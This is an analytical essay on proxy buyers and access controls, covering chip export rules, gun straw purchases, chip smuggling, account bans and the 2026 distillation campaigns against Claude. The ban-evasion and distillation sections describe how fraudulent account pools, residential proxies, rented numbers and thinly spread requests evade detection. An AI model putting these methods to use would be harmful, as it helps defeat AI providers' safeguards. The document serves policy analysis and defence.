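On November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on rented chips without waiting for the Senate to act. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls the chips but mostly does not restrict renting out computing power. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also requires a licence if the owner of a foreign data centre later starts serving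 such customers. Recommendation systems run by online shops and social media companies are exempt.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is roughly the trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

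990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds together data centres that are linked and share work. This makes it harder to stay below the threshold by splitting a job, the weakness in Egan and Heim's proposal. But a customer who rents 500 H100s from each of two unconnected data centres would still appear to fall below the threshold.

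The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States. BIS sees a high risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted, and American prosecutors allege that smugglers have sent AI servers to China through Southeast Asia.

BIS also removed AI model weights from the control list. It had added the weights of certain advanced models in January 2025 but never enforced the control. The November rule doesn't address whether a foreigner who uses a hosted model receives an export, and BIS is accepting comments on it until January 19, 2027.

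## Straw purchasers and other proxy buyers

An exporter can check a customer against the Entity List, but an unlisted company can still buy for a listed one. American gun dealers have faced the same problem for decades with straw purchasers, who are eligible to buy but do so for someone who is ineligible or wants to stay hidden. A straw purchaser lies about whom the gun is for, but their name, address and photograph are genuine, and the background check correctly finds nothing wrong.

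A hunter who buys a rifle for a neighbour, by prior agreement and with the neighbour's money, is making a straw purchase. A check on the hunter can't reveal the agreement, because the dealer sees the same customer and documents as in an ordinary sale. A hunter who buys a rifle, uses it for two years and then sells it is not a straw purchaser, because they told the dealer the truth on the day of the sale. Straw purchases also differ from theft, which avoids the check entirely, and from buying under a false name, which is identity fraud that a dealer may detect by examining the documents.

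### A Glock for an uncle

Licensed gun dealers in the United States must inspect a buyer's photo ID, record the buyer's name, age and place of residence, and run a federal background check for felony convictions and anything else that bars the purchase. The buyer also completes Form 4473, which asks whether the buyer is the "actual transferee/buyer" and warns that a false answer is a felony. Buying a gun as a genuine gift is allowed. The actual-buyer question is the dealer's main protection against straw purchases, but it relies on straw purchasers to answer honestly when they have the most reason to lie.

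In *Abramski v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court considered the legal significance of lying about who is actually buying a gun, with Justice Kagan writing the opinion. Bruce Abramski, a former police officer, thought he could get a discount on a Glock handgun for his uncle, who sent him a $400 cheque marked "Glock 19 handgun". Abramski told the dealer that he was the actual buyer, passed the background check and gave his uncle the gun. Federal agents found the uncle's receipt only because they were searching Abramski's home over a different crime.

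Abramski argued that only the person at the counter mattered under the law, and that his lie was harmless anyway because his uncle could legally own a gun. The court rejected both arguments five to four. Kagan reasoned that if only the person at the counter mattered, dealers would be checking the wrong person, and any felon could get a gun by sending someone with a clean record.

The dissenters objected that Congress had left gifts and private resales largely unregulated, which suggested that it never meant to follow each gun to its final owner. Kagan replied that a resale is a separate, later transaction. In a straw purchase, the real buyer has already arranged to pay for the gun and take it by the time the dealer sells it.

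Kagan compared Abramski's uncle to an eligible buyer who uses an alias. The dealer's records also help police trace guns, and many people who plan crimes can legally buy one. The offence is therefore broader than the usual idea of a straw purchase, since the uncle could legally own a gun and, as far as the opinion shows, was not trying to hide.

### How guns reach people who can't buy them

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) surveyed its agents about 9,708 closed trafficking investigations that began between 2017 and 2021. In 8,373 of them, agents identified at least one route by which guns reached the illegal market. The table combines the shares in ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Channels and Methods Used* with the averages in ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*.

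| Route | Share of cases | Average guns per case |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed dealing | 40.7% | 20.1 |
| Straw purchasing | 39.5% | 11.4 |
| Theft from licensed dealers | 17.3% | 13.9 |
| Theft from private owners | 7.9% | 14.0 |
| Corrupt licensed dealers | 1.6% | 57.3 |

Some cases involved more than one route. These are also shares of investigations, which may differ from shares of guns used in crime. Local police investigate most thefts from homes, for example, so ATF's files understate them. Straw purchases seem to supply people who use the guns. Agents linked trafficked guns to a shooting in 24 per cent of straw purchasing cases where they had this information, compared with 15 per cent of all cases.

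Most of the people who recruited straw purchasers already knew them. Of the 1,327 recruiters in ATF's *Characteristics of Firearm Traffickers, End Users, and Defendants* whose relationship to the straw purchaser was known, 59 per cent were friends or associates of a friend, 25 per cent were spouses or partners and 11 per cent were relatives. Agents described only 10 per cent of the relationships as financial, meaning that the straw purchaser expected money. A barred buyer may therefore need only a friend or partner with a clean record who is willing to do a favour.

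### Prosecutions under the 2022 law

Before 2022, federal prosecutors mainly charged straw purchasers with lying. A material lie to a dealer carries up to 10 years in prison, and a false statement in the dealer's records up to five. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act made straw purchasing a separate offence. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2026 Primer Firearms* (2026), the offence covers buying a gun for someone who is barred from having one, who plans to use it in a felony, or who will pass it to such a person. The maximum sentence is 15 years, or 25 if the purchaser knows or has reason to believe that someone will use the gun in a felony. Abramski's purchase would probably fall outside this offence, because his uncle was eligible and had no known criminal plans, but the older laws would still apply.

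By March 31, 2026, prosecutors had charged 1,065 people under the new law and convicted more than 320 of them, according to the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *On Fourth Anniversary of Bipartisan Gun Safety Law's Passage, Gillibrand Announces 1,000+* (2026). These totals include people charged with a new trafficking offence, which seems to account for most of the cases. NCJA's *Feds charge 250 people under new law on gun trafficking* reports that only 80 of the first 250 or so defendants faced the straw purchase charge.

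The new charge is still uncommon. TRAC's *Weapons Prosecutions for June 2026* (2026) counts five defendants that month whose main charge was straw purchasing, compared with 531 charged mainly under the section that covers both lying to dealers and illegal possession. Some of those 531 may also have been straw purchasers. ATF reports that it referred 182 per cent more straw purchasing cases to prosecutors in 2025 than in 2024. As with diversion cases, the count alone can't show whether straw purchases became more common.

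### Cold medicine, bank accounts and pain clinics

Proxies can also help someone get around a quantity limit, even if that person is allowed to buy the product. If ten people each buy the monthly limit of 9 grams of pseudoephedrine for the same methamphetamine producer, the producer gets 90 grams without any buyer exceeding the limit. The purchases are still illegal because the buyers know the drug will be used to make methamphetamine, but each one looks like an ordinary purchase of cold medicine in the shop's logbook.

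Money mules move criminals' money through their own bank accounts. Some do it for a share of the money, while others believe they are doing a real job or helping a romantic partner they met online. The bank's know-your-customer check identifies the mule, but not the person whose money it is. The network that laundered $470 million through TD Bank relied largely on other people's accounts. Unlike a gun dealer, a bank can keep watching its customers after the initial check, and it should notice a student who repeatedly receives thousands of dollars from strangers and sends it abroad the same day.

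The dealers who paid people to visit Florida's pain clinics also used proxies. A doctor can examine such a patient and may even find back pain, but can't tell from the examination who will take the pills. People who resell access to AI accounts create a similar problem for the provider.

### Front companies for AI chips

A company can also be a proxy buyer, and can place much larger orders than a friend or relative could. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes four American prosecutions filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Prosecutors charged 11 people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. In the alleged schemes, a front company bought the hardware legally, the paperwork named a customer who never received it, and a broker in Southeast Asia redirected it to China. One of the front companies was Janford Realtor, supposedly a property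 business in Tampa, Florida.

Some of the defendants worked for the suppliers. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over servers worth at least $2.5 billion (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026). In August prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager and Super Micro employees, over 130 advanced servers (China Economic Review, *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China*, 2026). If these allegations are true, better checks on customers would have helped only if someone other than the accused employees had carried them out.

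In October, federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on allegations that he smuggled another $300 million of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). These figures can't be reliably added together, because the reports evidently count different things and may overlap. Faisal's total for four cases is smaller than the value given for the Super Micro case alone.

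Estimates of total chip smuggling vary widely. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They worked from public reports of smuggling and made assumptions about how much went unreported. The *Financial Times* used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals to conclude that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in the three months after the United States tightened its controls in spring 2025. That figure covers only sales for which reporters found evidence.

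Chips can also be resold or leased after a genuine purchase. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation into Chinese-owned companies based in the United States, some of which had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. That alone doesn't make them straw purchasers, just as a hunter isn't a straw purchaser merely because he later sells his rifle. But it shows that an American address is weak evidence of who will end up using the chips. The November rule on chip exports still relies on that evidence when it exempts companies with American headquarters.

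### What a barred buyer has to pay

Controls on proxies can work even if they don't stop every purchase, because they can make the goods more expensive for the barred buyer. Suppose each proxy can buy only a limited number of items, charges a fixed fee, and has some chance of getting caught before handing the items over. If the barred buyer pays for everything in advance and loses it when a proxy gets caught, the average cost of each item that arrives is:

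(shop price + fee ÷ cap) ÷ (1 − chance of detection)

In this invented example, the shop price is $500, the cap is five items, the fee is $300 and the chance of detection is 10 per cent. The fee adds $60 to the price of each item, and the losses raise the total cost per item from $560 to $622. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

| Change | Cost per item | Remedies that work this way |
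|---|---|---|
| None | $622 | |
| Fee rises from $300 to $600 | $689 | Liability for the proxy |
| Chance of detection rises from 10% to 30% | $800 | Tracing, pooled purchase records, checks after sale |
| Cap falls from five items to one | $889 | Purchase caps, with pooled records to enforce them |

Caps and penalties reinforce each other. Doubling the fee adds $67 per item when the cap is five, but $333 when the cap is one, because the proxy can no longer spread the fee over several items.

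If the proxy is a friend who charges nothing, the cost is $556 whatever the cap, so a cap can work only by limiting quantity. Someone with six willing friends could get 30 items under a cap of five, but only six under a cap of one. ATF's findings about friends and partners suggest that this matters a great deal for guns.

Front companies that buy chips have no such cap. Suppose one charges $1 million to buy 1,000 servers at $300,000 each. The fee adds $1,000 per server, or about 0.3 per cent, and even a tenfold increase would bring that to only about 3 per cent. Losing a shipment would matter far more. The example leaves out the barred buyer's own risk of prison, which could be the strongest deterrent.

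### How well the remedies work

A severe penalty makes a proxy charge more only if the proxy knows about it and expects to get caught. ATF's public campaign, *Don't Lie for the Other Guy*, warns that "a favor can be a felony", a useful message when so many proxies are friends of the real buyer. But the penalty often comes late. According to the Justice Department's *Portsmouth man sentenced to over three years in prison for straw-purchasing firearms*, a 24-year-old Virginian bought guns for his drug dealer and others. By the time he was in court, three of the guns had been involved in acts of violence and several were still missing.

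Recruiters can replace a proxy who goes to prison, so there is a good case for concentrating on recruiters. The IRS's *Inmate who ran gun trafficking organization from state prison sentenced* (2026) describes Shawn Bisnauth, who used a smuggled phone to direct straw purchases for a drug cartel from a South Carolina prison. A judge sentenced him to another 25 years. The case also shows that a recruiter doesn't need to be near the shop.

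Federal law doesn't cap how many guns a person can buy, though dealers must report anyone who buys multiple handguns within five days. Virginia introduced a limit of one handgun a month in 1993. Weil and Knox (1996) studied traced guns that police had recovered in the north-eastern states. Guns sold after the limit took effect had about two-thirds lower odds of having come from Virginia than guns sold before it. This is good evidence that the limit disrupted purchases in Virginia, but it doesn't show how much the total supply fell, because traffickers could have switched to buying in other states.

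When police recover a gun, they can ask ATF to trace it. ATF's tracing centre contacts the manufacturer or importer, the wholesaler and the dealer in turn until it identifies a purchaser (ATF, 2025). After a straw purchase, that purchaser is the proxy, so investigators still have to find out who received the gun. In the trafficking investigations from 2017 to 2021, police recovered 96,811 guns and related items, but ATF could trace only 12,313 of them to a purchaser. Many of the rest were silencers, conversion devices or homemade guns without serial numbers. Of the traced guns with a known sale date, 39 per cent were recovered within a year of sale, when the proxy might still remember the recruiter's name.

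Pooling records lets investigators spot patterns that a single shop's records don't show. The share of ATF's trafficking cases that began with a referral from its crime gun intelligence centres, which combine traces with other evidence, rose from 13 per cent in 2017 to 33 per cent in 2021. Many states link shops electronically so that they can block cold medicine sales to customers who have already reached the limit elsewhere. GAO found in 2013 that these systems helped enforce the limits but had not reduced the number of methamphetamine labs, partly because producers recruited more buyers. Pooled records are therefore better at catching one person who buys too much than a large group who each stay within the limit.

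Checks after sale suit AI servers better than guns or pills, because a server should stay in a known data centre where an official can inspect it. Nobody routinely visits gun buyers at home to see whether they still have the gun. But the inspector must be able to tell whether a server is the right one, and prosecutors allege that the Super Micro group used fake equipment to deceive an American inspector. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) mentions an inspection involving 2,107 servers, so one successful deception could conceal a large diversion.

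## Software licences, account bans and ban evasion

A company that sells access to a program running on its own computers can revoke that access by closing the customer's account. Hardware is harder to control, because an inspector who discovers that a restricted AI server has gone to China can't bring it back. Revocation can take effect in seconds, but the customer may open another account the same day.

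### From installed software to hosted services

A software licence is permission to use a program under conditions set by its copyright owner. If an architect breaks the licence for a design program installed on an office computer, the publisher can terminate the licence, but the program will still run. The publisher has to find out about the breach and then sue. BSA, an industry group with an interest in a high figure, estimated that 37 per cent of the software on personal computers in 2017 was unlicensed. Many publishers made their programs contact a server to confirm the licence, but pirates distributed copies with that check removed.

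With software as a service, a customer gets a login instead of a copy of the program. The provider can see when the customer uses the program, and often what for, and can cut off access.

Some providers promise not to look at their customers' data, so they may learn of misuse on their own servers only from outsiders. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off certain cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's servers to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. According to *The Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere by the time Microsoft acted.

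### Why most bans rest on a contract

Customers usually agree to an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses, when they sign up. A provider that suspects a breach can suspend the account while it investigates, or close it permanently.

In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business suspended Parler, a social network, over posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that its contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. The judge declined to order Amazon to restore the service, because other terms that Amazon had written into the contract allowed an immediate suspension.

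The law usually lets a software company choose its customers, so the company can set stricter rules than the law requires and change them quickly. Anthropic, for example, doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. But breaking a contract isn't necessarily a crime, and foreign customers are hard to sue, so the only practical penalty is often to close the account.

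Appeals usually go to the company that imposed the ban. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons for a suspension, and requires online platforms to offer a complaints process and access to an outside body that handles disputes. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for services that publish users' posts, so the rules are poorly suited to a company that sells answers from a model.

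### Banned users who return to Wikipedia

Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied ban evasion on Wikipedia, where a banned user can easily open another account because the site doesn't ask for personal details. They started with 18,707 groups of accounts, each of which moderators had traced to a single operator. They matched banned accounts with the next account the same operator opened and kept only the first match from any group, which left 8,551 pairs.

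Banned users who came back had been less obvious offenders than other banned users. They had sworn less, and their original accounts typically lasted 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for the others.

The median evader opened a new account four days and 20 hours after the ban. The new account lasted three and a half days, and 68 per cent of new accounts had shorter lives than the ones they replaced. Evaders whose new accounts survived longer chose usernames less like their old ones and swore less, but they went back to the same pages slightly more often than other evaders did. Evaders can easily change their names and manners, but giving up the pages they care about would defeat the purpose of returning.

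These figures describe only evaders whom moderators caught a second time, so they probably make evasion look less successful than it is. Niverthi and colleagues cite Reddit's estimate that its moderators identify only 10 per cent of evaders. The researchers also left out people who returned and behaved well, although a ban has arguably worked if it leads someone to behave well.

The researchers then trained a program to recognise evaders. They measured its accuracy as the chance that it gives a randomly chosen evader a higher score than a randomly chosen account that isn't one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

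| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Predict, at the time of a ban, who will return | 0.78 |
| Tell a returning user from an innocent newcomer after three edits | 0.85 |
| Tell a returning user from other malicious accounts | 0.90 |

The program was also good at finding a known evader's earlier account. In 99 per cent of cases, it ranked the right one in the top five of about 50 banned accounts.

The newcomer test included about 57 innocent accounts for each evader. A real site would have many more innocent accounts per evader, so a program this accurate could still flag mostly innocent people. Niverthi and colleagues advise moderators not to punish anyone purely on suspicion of evasion.

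### Linking accounts by mistake

A commercial provider can collect more information about its users than Wikipedia does. The table lists common signals that two accounts belong to the same person.

| Signal | Who might share it innocently | How an evader avoids a match |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | A household, office or university | Sends traffic through a stranger's home connection |
| Payment card | A family or an employer | Uses a virtual or stolen card |
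| Phone number | The next owner of a recycled number | Rents a number |
| Device | Siblings, library users, a second-hand buyer | Uses another device |
| Behaviour | Colleagues who share a template | Mixes in unrelated requests |

If a university bans a student's account for fraud and also blocks the network address, a whole hall of residence may lose access. A provider can reduce such errors by requiring several signals to match. But the signals aren't independent, and a family that shares a laptop, a card and an internet connection will match on all three. A professional evader keeps these signals separate, so a strict matching rule may catch families more reliably than it catches professionals.

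### Free credits, stolen keys and tolerant hosts

Cloud companies attract fraudulent sign-ups because they give new customers free credit. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes resellers who register accounts in bulk to collect the credit. Anthropic has found that fraudsters most often exploit its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups. These programmes make access easier for people with little money or few credentials, so tightening them burdens the users they were meant to help.

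Thieves also use other people's accounts. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group, alleging that it had used customers' stolen API keys to reach OpenAI models on Microsoft's servers and resold the access to people who made abusive images. Closing the account in such a case would punish the victim, so the provider needs to cancel the stolen key and issue a new one.

Some companies that rent out servers deliberately ignore complaints about their customers, so a ban has to come from those companies' own suppliers. In November 2008, two companies that connected the Californian hosting company McColo to the internet cut it off because of the spammers it served. Worldwide spam fell by roughly two-thirds almost immediately, but returned to its earlier level within about five months as the spammers found other hosts.

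### The February 2026 campaigns against Claude

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the laboratories' aim as distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's answers.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence described |
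|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies on political topics | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer use, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its published product plans |

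The laboratories reached Claude through commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

The accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could produce legitimately. Individual prompts, such as a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning, also looked harmless. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

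Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When the company released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it had high confidence in all three attributions and that, in some cases, other companies had seen the same people on their platforms. However, it published a summary of the evidence and not the underlying logs, so outsiders couldn't check the attributions. It also has a commercial interest in the accusation, and used the same announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

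The evidence is stronger on who used the accounts than on how much they gained, because payment records and metadata can show that a laboratory's employees sent the requests but not what share of the next model's ability came from the answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges seem a small basis for a claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models.

### What the accused and their defenders replied

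Many commentators were unsympathetic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion the previous September to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the accounts were fraudulent. Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits against the three laboratories at that point.

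The accused firms had still not responded by July, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026). Chinese officials and experts responded instead. Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, called the controversy over distillation mistaken and counterproductive. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic later accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of Claude conversations for distillation.

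In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Anthropic and the agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate. They object to the use of false identities and the breach of terms of use, which the ministry's general defence of distillation doesn't address. The ministry's legal objection is stronger, since breaking an American company's terms of use is not in itself a crime.

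Independent researchers raised a better objection when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they saw no evidence for the distillation claims and that some credited the model's technical innovations. The agencies later asserted that Moonshot had used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But because of the export order in June, Fable had been on sale for less than three weeks in total before Kimi K3 appeared. MiniMax's 24-hour switch suggests that a laboratory can use new data quickly in the last stages of training, but most of Kimi K3's training must have happened before anyone could use Fable.

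### What changed after the bans

Anthropic tightened verification for students, security researchers and start-ups, and began sharing technical signs of the campaigns with other laboratories and cloud companies. In April, OpenAI and Google joined Anthropic in working against copying.

The campaigns grew despite the bans. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of holding 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts in about six weeks. By September it had attributed campaigns since February to seven laboratories. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) counts 151 million exchanges for Alibaba between May and July, 23 million for Moonshot in the same months, and 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, but the February bans did not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot.

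Alibaba had prepared for bans. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. On its busiest day, it ran nearly 3 million exchanges through just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account.

Moonshot spread its requests much more thinly than Alibaba. Over ten days it secretly forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from its customers, who thought they were using Kimi. It used 5,380 accounts, so each averaged fewer than six requests a day. A limit on each account's use might have caught Alibaba, but not Moonshot.

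Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and ban them together. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those that don't provide it. This spares most customers the check but misses rule-breakers who don't look suspicious.

Zhipu, another of the seven laboratories, gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable because of the model's stronger safeguards. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which they thought were less well protected. Anthropic has seen no attempts to extract skills from its Mythos models, which only vetted customers can use. Vetting may have kept the laboratories out, or they may have had enough to gain from the models on open sale.

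The agencies recommend another response, which is for companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A distiller who doesn't notice will train on worse data and has no reason to open a new account. But a provider that wrongly suspects an honest customer would secretly give that customer worse answers, and the customer might not know to complain, as they would if they lost their account.

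### What makes a ban costly

A ban hurts more if a new identity is expensive or doesn't last long:

identity cost per exchange = price of a new identity ÷ exchanges before the next ban

If a false identity costs $10 and lasts for 700 exchanges, each exchange costs 1.4 cents. If the provider detects the account after 70 exchanges, each one costs 14 cents. An identity check that raised the price of a false identity to $100 would have the same effect, but every honest customer would also have to go through it.

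Many identities cost far less than $10. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers launched in December 2025, tracks the price of getting a fake account past phone verification. The average was $0.26 with an American number and $4.93 with a Japanese one.

Uren reports that agents in the Chinese grey market get past live face checks, which should be harder to beat, by travelling to poor countries and recruiting real people to complete them. These recruits do the same job as straw purchasers. Zilan Qian of ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, finds that every control the American companies have added has led to a set of services for getting round it.

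Despite these expenses, grey-market customers can pay 70 to 90 per cent less than the official price for Claude. Resellers use up free credits, split one subscription among several people and sell records of their customers' conversations to AI laboratories. Some charge for Claude but supply a cheaper model. The discount is so large that a reseller could pay much more for identities and still undercut Anthropic. Uren concludes that the market will adapt to anything short of an outright ban. He predicted in early July that the market would soon offer Fable, and the agencies' claim about Kimi K3, if true, supports him.

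For a banned user, losing a reputation can be worse than having to open a new account. An online seller, for example, can't move ten years of good reviews to a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that where people can easily change names, a community can discourage them from abandoning a bad reputation by distrusting all newcomers, though this also hurts honest newcomers. An AI provider can apply this by giving new accounts low limits that rise over time. A testing firm that waited weeks for Anthropic's Red Team Access also has more to lose from a ban than someone with a day-old account.

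The company behind a reseller's disposable accounts may have a reputation to protect. Anthropic has pointed out to American lawmakers that Alibaba is listed in New York and does business in the United States. Uren thinks penalising named companies is more promising than chasing accounts, but doubts that the US government will risk its relations with Beijing. Reuters reported that the government had planned in June to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, but then held back.

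Companies can also share their bans, so that someone whom Anthropic removes can't simply move to OpenAI. The agencies want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare what they see, since the laboratories spread their requests across all of them. But an innocent person banned by one company could then lose access to the others too. British banks already share records of suspected fraud through a body called Cifas, and a record there can make it hard to open an account for up to six years. A person can challenge it with the bank, then with Cifas, and then with an independent ombudsman who can tell the bank to remove it.

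## Why information is harder to control than physical goods

When customs officers seize smuggled AI servers, the smugglers lose them, but a company that closes an account doesn't recover what the customer has already saved. Anthropic's bans cut three Chinese laboratories off from Claude, but the laboratories kept the answers they had collected.

Copying a file costs almost nothing, however much someone spent on the original. The owner still has the original and may never notice the copy. A pharmacy can detect stolen tablets by counting its stock, but copying a file leaves no shortage for an inspector to find. No one can recall a file once it has spread, because every recipient can make more copies. Microbes can multiply too, but they need the right conditions to survive, and someone has to carry or post them.

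One leak of a file can therefore supply everyone. Suppose *n* trusted organisations each hold a copy of a secret file, and each has an independent chance *p* of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each organisation that holds a secret has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 39 per cent with 50 organisations and 87 per cent with 200. A thief needs to rob only one of them to get the whole secret, whereas robbing one of 200 pharmacies yields only that pharmacy's tablets.

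### What a copied file leaves out

A file may be useless without tacit skill, which people gain through practice and can't fully write down. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume production of Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads. GAO found in 2009 that officials had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Engineers reconstructed the process, but the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that Fogbank depended on an impurity in the old ingredients that the original workers had not known about.

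People who obtain information may also lack the equipment to use it. Some information becomes less useful over time. An exploit stops working on a computer once the owner installs the patch, though a weapon design can stay useful for decades.

### Encryption code

American law classed strong encryption software as a munition until 1996, and exporting it required a licence. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, gave away PGP, a program that encrypts email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for three years before dropping the case without charges.

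In 1994 the US State Department decided that a book of encryption code could be exported freely, but that a disk containing the same code needed a licence. PGP's makers later printed the encryption program's source code in books totalling thousands of pages and shipped them to Europe, where volunteers scanned them back into a working program.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government in 1995 because it said he needed a licence to publish an encryption method and its code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in his favour, two to one. It held that his source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected speech and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion. The full court withdrew this ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the ruling never became binding precedent. Its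 reasoning might not extend to AI model weights, because they are billions of numbers that people don't read to learn what a programmer meant.

US export controls on encryption restricted companies more effectively than they restricted the spread of encryption software. American firms could export web browsers only with weak encryption, typically using a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days with about 120 computers. Foreigners who cared about secrecy could get the encryption program PGP, so the controls probably helped intelligence agencies mainly against people who relied on their browser's built-in encryption. The controls also left a lasting security problem. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted export-strength encryption and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using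 it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had worked out the design from published material, interviews and visits to weapons plants. But American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret even if someone arrives at them without seeing a government document.

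A federal judge blocked publication in March, although he accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide. On September 16 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher that contained much of the same information, and the government dropped its case the next day. The order had delayed publication by about six months, but the lawsuit had also drawn attention to the article and confirmed that Morland was broadly right.

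There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a bomb. A hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, as well as materials that only a large industrial programme can make. These obstacles probably limited the damage far more than the court order did.

### Gun design files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group based in Texas, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that anyone with a suitable 3D printer could make. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department, citing arms export rules, told the group to remove them. Copies stayed up on file-sharing sites.

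The government agreed in 2018 to let the group publish its files, but several states persuaded a court to block publication. A 2020 rule still required a licence to post gun files that a printer could use directly. By then, anyone who wanted the Liberator files had had seven years to find them, so the restrictions had done little except keep the files off reputable sites.

At first the gun's poor quality was the bigger obstacle. One Liberator exploded the first time the ATF test-fired it. Hobbyists then improved the designs. The FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun whose plans appeared in 2020, is designed to be built without the parts that European law regulates, and rebels in Myanmar have fought with it.

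### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. In December a US government advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the results without the methods. The board wanted scientists with a legitimate need, such as those who watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses, to receive the full papers, but officials never found a workable way to limit access to those scientists.

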